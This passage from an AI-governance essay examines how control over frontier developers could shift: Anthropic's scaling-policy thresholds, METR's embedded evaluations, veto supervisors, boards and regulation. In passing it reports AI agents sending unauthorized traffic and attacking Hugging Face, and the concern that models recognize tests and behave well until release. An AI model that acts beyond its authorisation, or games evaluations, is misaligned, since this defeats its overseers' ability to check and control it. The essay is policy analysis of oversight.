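The managers may also run the test. If they used a quick version that caught only 30% of dangerous models, the trustees' chance of taking over would fall from 60% to about 20%, without anyone falsifying a result. The managers might sincerely think the quick version was good enough.

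If the warning sign appears, the managers will want to renegotiate the deal, and the trustees will need the managers' help to run the company. OpenAI's directors had an unconditional right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but reversed their decision within five days. Lenders often waive a broken covenant in return for a fee or a higher interest rate. This is usually harmless because the lender and the borrower bear most of the loss. A waiver at an AI developer could suit both the trustees and the managers while leaving the public with the risk.

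If the test is clean, the trustees would still think there was a 17% chance that the model was dangerous and would want to block it, but they would have given up their veto. The deal gives them control when the warning sign appears, but honest managers would agree with them then anyway. After a clean test, when the two sides still disagree, the trustees have no control. The deal therefore protects better against managers who ignore harm to outsiders than against managers who sincerely think the risk is low. With a more sensitive test that caught 95% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower the trustees' estimate to 9%, and they could accept the release.

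Some harm will also occur before any test shows a warning sign. OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has tied its conduct to warning signs since September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed certain capability levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the strongest part of the policy as a pledge to stop training at a certain threshold unless the company could be sure the AI would be safe. The policy limited what executives could do but did not transfer their control to anyone else.

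Agreed warning signs have had some effect at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What AI systems would have to be able to do |
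|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

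In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge to pause. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

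In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish goals for its safety work and a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes both as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels on its own. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

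The timing resembles the renegotiation problem. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the decision on Opus 4.6 was probably not the main cause. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold.

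Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. GovAI thinks it is better to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI's first point is reasonable, but it also shows that the old pledge was weak as a contract, since Anthropic could cancel it without the consent of anyone it was meant to protect.

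Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no veto. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. Both decision makers are therefore founders with large shareholdings.

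The policy has one real case in which control shifts. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust a veto it otherwise lacks. But the trigger depends on the executives' own reasoning, so they could avoid it by relying on a different argument. The board could also amend the rule later.

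Since April the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust has these powers whether or not the executives find that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has defined the research threshold three times in under five months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant overall progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research while other factors kept the overall pace constant or falling. It argued that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic, which the threshold restricts, made it a week before the date of the models assessed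 in its August Risk Report.

OpenAI's safety rules also contain thresholds, such as the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes further requirements. Staff must now write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. Crossing a threshold changes what staff must show but does not transfer control, because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release whether or not a threshold has been crossed.

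### Who could certify a warning sign?

Lenders rely on independent auditors to check a borrower's accounts. The closest equivalent for AI is an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and tried to measure how much faster the company was improving its models. This is close to the measurement that the research threshold requires.

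In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

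METR's later estimates, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes, compare Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
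| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If control of Anthropic had depended on whether this figure was above two, the result would have depended on the evaluator's statistical assumptions. Even an exact figure would not have been enough, because under the policy it also matters whether AI caused the acceleration and whether more is likely to follow. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but was very uncertain.

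On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can publish without an Anthropic veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

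Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November report on the pace of research, and it used that right heavily. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

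In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A month earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators publish. Redactions do less damage to a contractual trigger than to public debate, because the trigger needs only a yes or no from someone both sides trust. A bank can similarly rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice. Delays could do more harm than redactions, since a company could release a model before the finding was published.

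**Independence.** METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

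Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last objection matters most here, because an evaluator whose finding would take control from the executives needs a contract that they cannot end when they expect that finding. The Trust could hold that contract, since it already approves the reviewers of Risk Reports.

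On October 20, METR published a separate review of the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) might have missed problems because they worked only from the company's internal report, without the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not redact anything.

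Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

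Measuring models' abilities is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. If they do, a dangerous model might behave well until after its release.

If evaluators can miss the warning sign, a contract could give the trustees control unless an evaluator can rule the danger out. Plover's managers would then have to consider the chance that nobody can rule it out, which may be far higher than 5%. If they put that chance at 50%, they would expect to lose 50 in exchange for a veto worth 20, and would refuse to sign. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required the company to make a positive case that each model was well short of the thresholds. By February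 2026 the company was finding that case increasingly hard to make for automated research.

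## What other divisions of control have been proposed?

A contract that transfers control when a warning sign appears depends on how good the test for that sign is. Other proposals divide control permanently, whatever the tests show. By Weiss's criteria, structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic must change what companies decide about safety without driving away so much money and talent that the public loses more than it gains.

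A structure could meet both conditions and still give the decision to someone who is wrong about the risk. So it also matters whether a proposal addresses conflicting interests or differing beliefs, and whose beliefs would determine the decision.

| Who gets the extra power | Main problem addressed | Whose belief decides | Why the company would comply | Cost to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor with a veto over a few actions | Interests | The more cautious side's | A contract, and later a law | Fairly low |
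| A guardian with its own staff and budget | Interests and lack of information | The guardian's | Power over the board | Higher if the guardian often overrules managers |
| Directors chosen because they disagree | Beliefs | The middle director's | Ordinary board powers | Low unless the board deadlocks |
| A government with board seats or a special share | Interests | That of whoever is in office | The charter and the state's other powers | Hard to predict |
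| Citizens chosen by lot | Interests and values | The panel majority's | Only a charter or law could force it | Unknown |
| Shareholders voting on values | Interests | The shareholder majority's | Ordinary voting rights | Low |
| A regulator of all developers | Interests and competition | The regulator's | Legal penalties | Shared with domestic rivals |

### A veto over a few dangerous actions

A company could stay under ordinary control except for its most dangerous decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer with the power to stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and the operation of AI agents outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The paper counts people as having control only if they can detect a serious problem,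 challenge the decision and stop it while stopping it would still help. By this definition, embedded evaluators have no control, because they can inspect and publish but can't stop a decision.

A veto over releases should cost investors less than losing control of the board. Suppose Plover's investors expect trustees who control the board to cost them 30 by running the ordinary business badly and 10 by refusing releases. If outsiders would gain 50 from the refusals and nothing from the trustees' control of ordinary business, a veto over releases would protect outsiders just as well and cost investors 10 instead of 40.

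The more cautious side always wins on the listed actions. If the executives put the risk at 2% and the supervisor puts it at 20%, Plover holds the model back, and it does the same if the estimates are reversed. This settles the dispute without showing who is right, and if the cautious side is usually wrong, it often blocks actions needlessly. A veto also cannot be used to require safety research or to remove a chief executive who hides test results.

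Much depends on what is on the list. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets dangerous work proceed. They also point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which incidents to treat as minor. They propose a written record, made before each important decision, of who decided and who objected. The supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary.

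A developer facing a stop that threatened years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business with developers. Such a condition from cloud providers could have changed the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, when employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft because it had computers ready for them. But Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they would lose money by enforcing a stop. The stops would take effect only after a set number of developers had agreed to them, to avoid putting the first company to sign at a disadvantage.

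The evidence for this plan is thin. It consists of governance theory and a list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe these as illustrations, not as proof that the same mechanisms would work for AI. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

### Guardians with their own staff and money

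A veto is little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who learns the facts 30% of the time follows the subordinate's choice in 63% of cases. If a research staff helped the boss learn the facts 80% of the time, the boss would follow the subordinate's choice in only 18% of cases.

Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a test from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could kill astronauts. The two existing mission guardians, OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trustees, both fail this test. The Foundation has plenty of money, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees do not run the company, but they depend on it for money to hire anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a pooled fund, so that no developer pays the people who check it. Supervisors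 would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to an outside body, with a deadline at each step.

Finding researchers who think independently would be harder than paying them. A hundred researchers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than a thousandth of the cash Anthropic held in October. But most people who can do the work have worked for a developer or may want to, and they may share the industry's beliefs even if they own no shares.

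Staff and legal powers do not guarantee action either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Weiss is more skeptical about guardians in general. Directors who want to protect the public may still be worse at judging a product's risks than the founders who built it, and a company's suppliers and investors can pressure them without holding a vote. Weiss advises policymakers to find out who actually holds power in a company before relying on its legal structure. Weiss argues from theory and from how start-ups usually raise money, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the main cases, and does not measure how often guardians fail.

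Weiss also thinks these structures cost too much for most AI start-ups. Anthropic is an exception so far, since investors paid $83 a share for stock that gives them almost no say in its decisions. OpenAI's investors, however, insisted on ending the profit cap. Investors seem more willing to give up control than profit, at least when a company is growing as fast as these two. A small start-up with an unproven product may not get the same terms.

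### Boards of people who disagree

A board could address differing beliefs directly by including people known to disagree about the danger. Neither a veto nor a better-informed guardian addresses them directly. Such a board might also learn more, because in Che and Kartik's model, people who disagree with a decision maker have a reason to look for evidence.

A board vote would still depend on whose beliefs count. Suppose Plover's seven directors put the risk of a release at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and each votes for a release if they put its risk below 10% and against it otherwise. The board approves the release by four votes to three. If someone who puts the risk at 12% replaces the director who put it at 1%, the board rejects the release by four votes to three. Whoever picks the directors can therefore decide the result by choosing one person.

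A divided board may also fail to act when everyone wants a change. Jason Donaldson, Nadya Malenko and Giorgia Piacentino explain why in their 2020 article *Deadlock on the Board*. Suppose all of Plover's directors consider the chief executive the worst choice, but the cautious and bold directors must both agree to any replacement. The board can hire Ana only this year and Ben only next year.

| Chief executive | Yearly value to cautious directors | Yearly value to bold directors |
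|---|---|---|
| The current one | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 |

If the board hires Ana now, the cautious directors will refuse to replace her with Ben next year, so the bold directors will get 4 in each of the two years, or 8 in total. If the bold directors reject Ana, they get nothing this year but 10 next year, when everyone will accept Ben. So they reject Ana, and the worst candidate keeps the job for another year. The bold directors would accept her if they could trust the cautious directors to let her go later.

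Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino conclude that shareholders may do better with a director who leans to one side, and that a chief executive may welcome a divided board because it can't agree on a successor. At an AI developer, a tied board vote would keep a model unreleased if its release needs the board's approval, but a tie would also keep the chief executive in place.

Deadlock need not deter investors. On most of the start-up boards that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, directors whom both sides had approved could break a tie. This works if the two sides can find someone they both trust. On AI risk, a neutral director would still have to decide whether the probability is above or below 10%.

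### Public directors and golden shares

Governments have sometimes put their own directors on private boards. When Congress set up the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president appoint three of the 15 directors. Presidents also appointed five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company. George W. Bush's administration stopped filling those seats in 2004, and the government had to take control of the company in 2008. A few public directors can follow the board's discussions, but they cannot outvote the other directors, and a government that loses interest may leave their seats empty.

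A *golden share* lets a government veto specified decisions without holding a majority of the votes. The United States received one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. It covers decisions such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. Within months, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its veto.

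A state's veto is easier to enforce than a trustee's, because a government has other ways to punish a company that defies it. But nothing would stop a government from using a golden share in an AI developer to protect jobs, demand military access or hurry a release it thought would help against China. Its view of the risks could also change at the next election. A president who doesn't expect AI to do much harm would approve almost every model, while a more worried successor might reject the same models on the same evidence. Investors would have to price in both possibilities.

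### Citizens chosen by lot

A panel of randomly chosen citizens would have few members with shares in an AI company and none who sought the job. The best-known example of such a panel is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 members of the public spent five weekends hearing evidence and arguments about abortion. The assembly could only advise, and a majority recommended ending the constitutional ban. About 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

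AI companies have tried giving the public a more limited role. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The participants had no say over whether Anthropic released anything.

A panel of randomly chosen citizens that voted on releases would reflect the public's beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public thought an AI disaster short of extinction was much less likely than experts did, so citizens would not always be more cautious than experts. The vote would also depend on who happened to be chosen. If 55% of the public would oppose a release after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 99 would still approve it about one time in six.

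Citizens seem better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to estimating how much risk there is. A panel of citizens could meet once a year to set a limit, such as a 1% chance of a given harm, and specialists could then judge each model against it. This would separate values from beliefs, but each decision would still depend on what the specialists believe. The panel would also need the backing of a law or charter provision, because it would have no money, computers or staff to use as leverage.

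### Letting shareholders vote on values

Hart and Zingales would give shareholders the vote on questions of value. Their 2017 article *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* argues that people who care about more than money still do when they buy shares. In one of its examples, a Walmart shareholder worried about mass shootings could donate her dividends to a campaign for gun control, but it might be far cheaper for Walmart not to sell high-capacity gun magazines.

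Voting avoids the amoral drift that occurs when shareholders sell to a less scrupulous bidder. Suppose an early release would add $10 billion to a developer's profit and do $30 billion of expected harm to outsiders. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10,000 if it waits. She cares about a stranger's dollar only one hundred-thousandth as much as her own, so she counts the harm as a $300,000 loss of her own. She therefore votes to wait if her vote is decisive, and voting that way costs her nothing if it isn't. But selling to a bidder would pay her regardless of what the other shareholders did.

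A founder with 10% of the shares and the same concern for strangers would lose $1 billion by waiting and would vote for the release. Small shareholders' interests therefore conflict less with the public's, which counts against Van den Steen's advice to give control to people with large stakes.

The small shareholder's vote still depends on what she believes. If she thought the expected harm was only $500 million, she would count it as $5,000 and support the release. She probably knows little about the model, and the company can't show her everything without helping its rivals.

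A more immediate problem is that founders hold most of the general votes at Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, so a vote of all shareholders there would mainly reflect the founders' views. Excluding founders' votes might not bring much caution, since most of Meta's other shareholders do not seem to have wanted more oversight of its AI work.

### Rules for every developer

Changing one company's structure does little to restrain its rivals. In the earlier example of five developers, making one of them perfectly careful only slightly lowered the chance that someone would release a dangerous model. A public authority could lower that chance further because it can forbid a release by any company in its jurisdiction, even though it owns no shares and elects no directors.

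On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the US government that kind of control. He named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) gives the details. Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they sell it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would look for dangers such as loss of control. The government could block a training run or a release through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. An agency would also hold back models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

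This goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which would let the government block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for shared limits, but Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

**The wait.** Amodei's speed limit would stop a company from using a new frontier model to build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how fast AI can do that work:

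| Time a new model needs to build its successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |

A 90-day wait would allow only about four model generations a year, each built by the last, even if the work took almost no time. The actual delay would be shorter than in the table, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

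A fixed waiting period may still be too short for checking a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. They propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for which checks must be complete before the next step.

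Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. But a company might also choose 14 days solely because it feared that a less careful rival would take the lead. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

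*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had answered an earlier appeal by telling the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). Sacks is right that each company can slow itself down, but no company can make the least cautious one do so.

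Suppose all five developers have similar models, and that each developer, and the regulator, independently has a 20% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe:

| Who must approve a release | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a good model reaches nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer, for its own model | 67% | 0.03% |
| The regulator as well as the developer | 13% | 20% |
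| At least three of the five developers | 6% | 6% |

The regulator prevents most of the dangerous releases even though its judgment is no better than the companies'. A vote among developers does even better in this example, but it too would need a law to bind any developer that was outvoted.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making many small custom models cannot. A $50 million testing bill would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion, but it would ruin one that earned $20 million.

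VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. This is a reason to regulate small developers, which would make the cost problem worse. It would be better to exempt models below a capability threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest shared supervisory services for smaller developers, though they admit that large developers would keep some advantage.

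Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking easy protection would want the opposite on both points. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had still favored letting a federal law override state rules on the safety functions that law covered. Even so, strict rules can protect established companies from newcomers, so Anthropic might benefit from the plan whatever Amodei's reasons are, and whether or not the rules would reduce the danger.

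**When the regulator is wrong.** The 20% in the table assumes that mistakes are random, but a regulator with a mistaken belief would repeat the same mistake. In the earlier example, a model with a 5% risk was worth 50 to everyone together. A regulator who estimated that risk at 20% would block every such model, and because nobody could release one, no experience would correct the estimate. A regulator who estimated a 15% risk at 2% would approve models that each caused an average net loss of 50, and developers could cite the approvals as proof of safety.

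Letting states add stricter rules protects against a lax federal regulator but gives more power to the most cautious state, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If developers needed approval from ten states to sell nationally, and each state had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good model, at least one would refuse it about 40% of the time.

The regulator would also need something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage, when models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss dangerous abilities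 that a model gains later.

An American law would not directly bind Chinese developers. That would be a bigger problem if Lifland is right that safety needs many years of slower development than if Amodei is right that careful work can make the risk very small much sooner.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto and hopes this will lead to lighter rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more about haste. Nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean in practice, and Leicht expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready when they decide to act.
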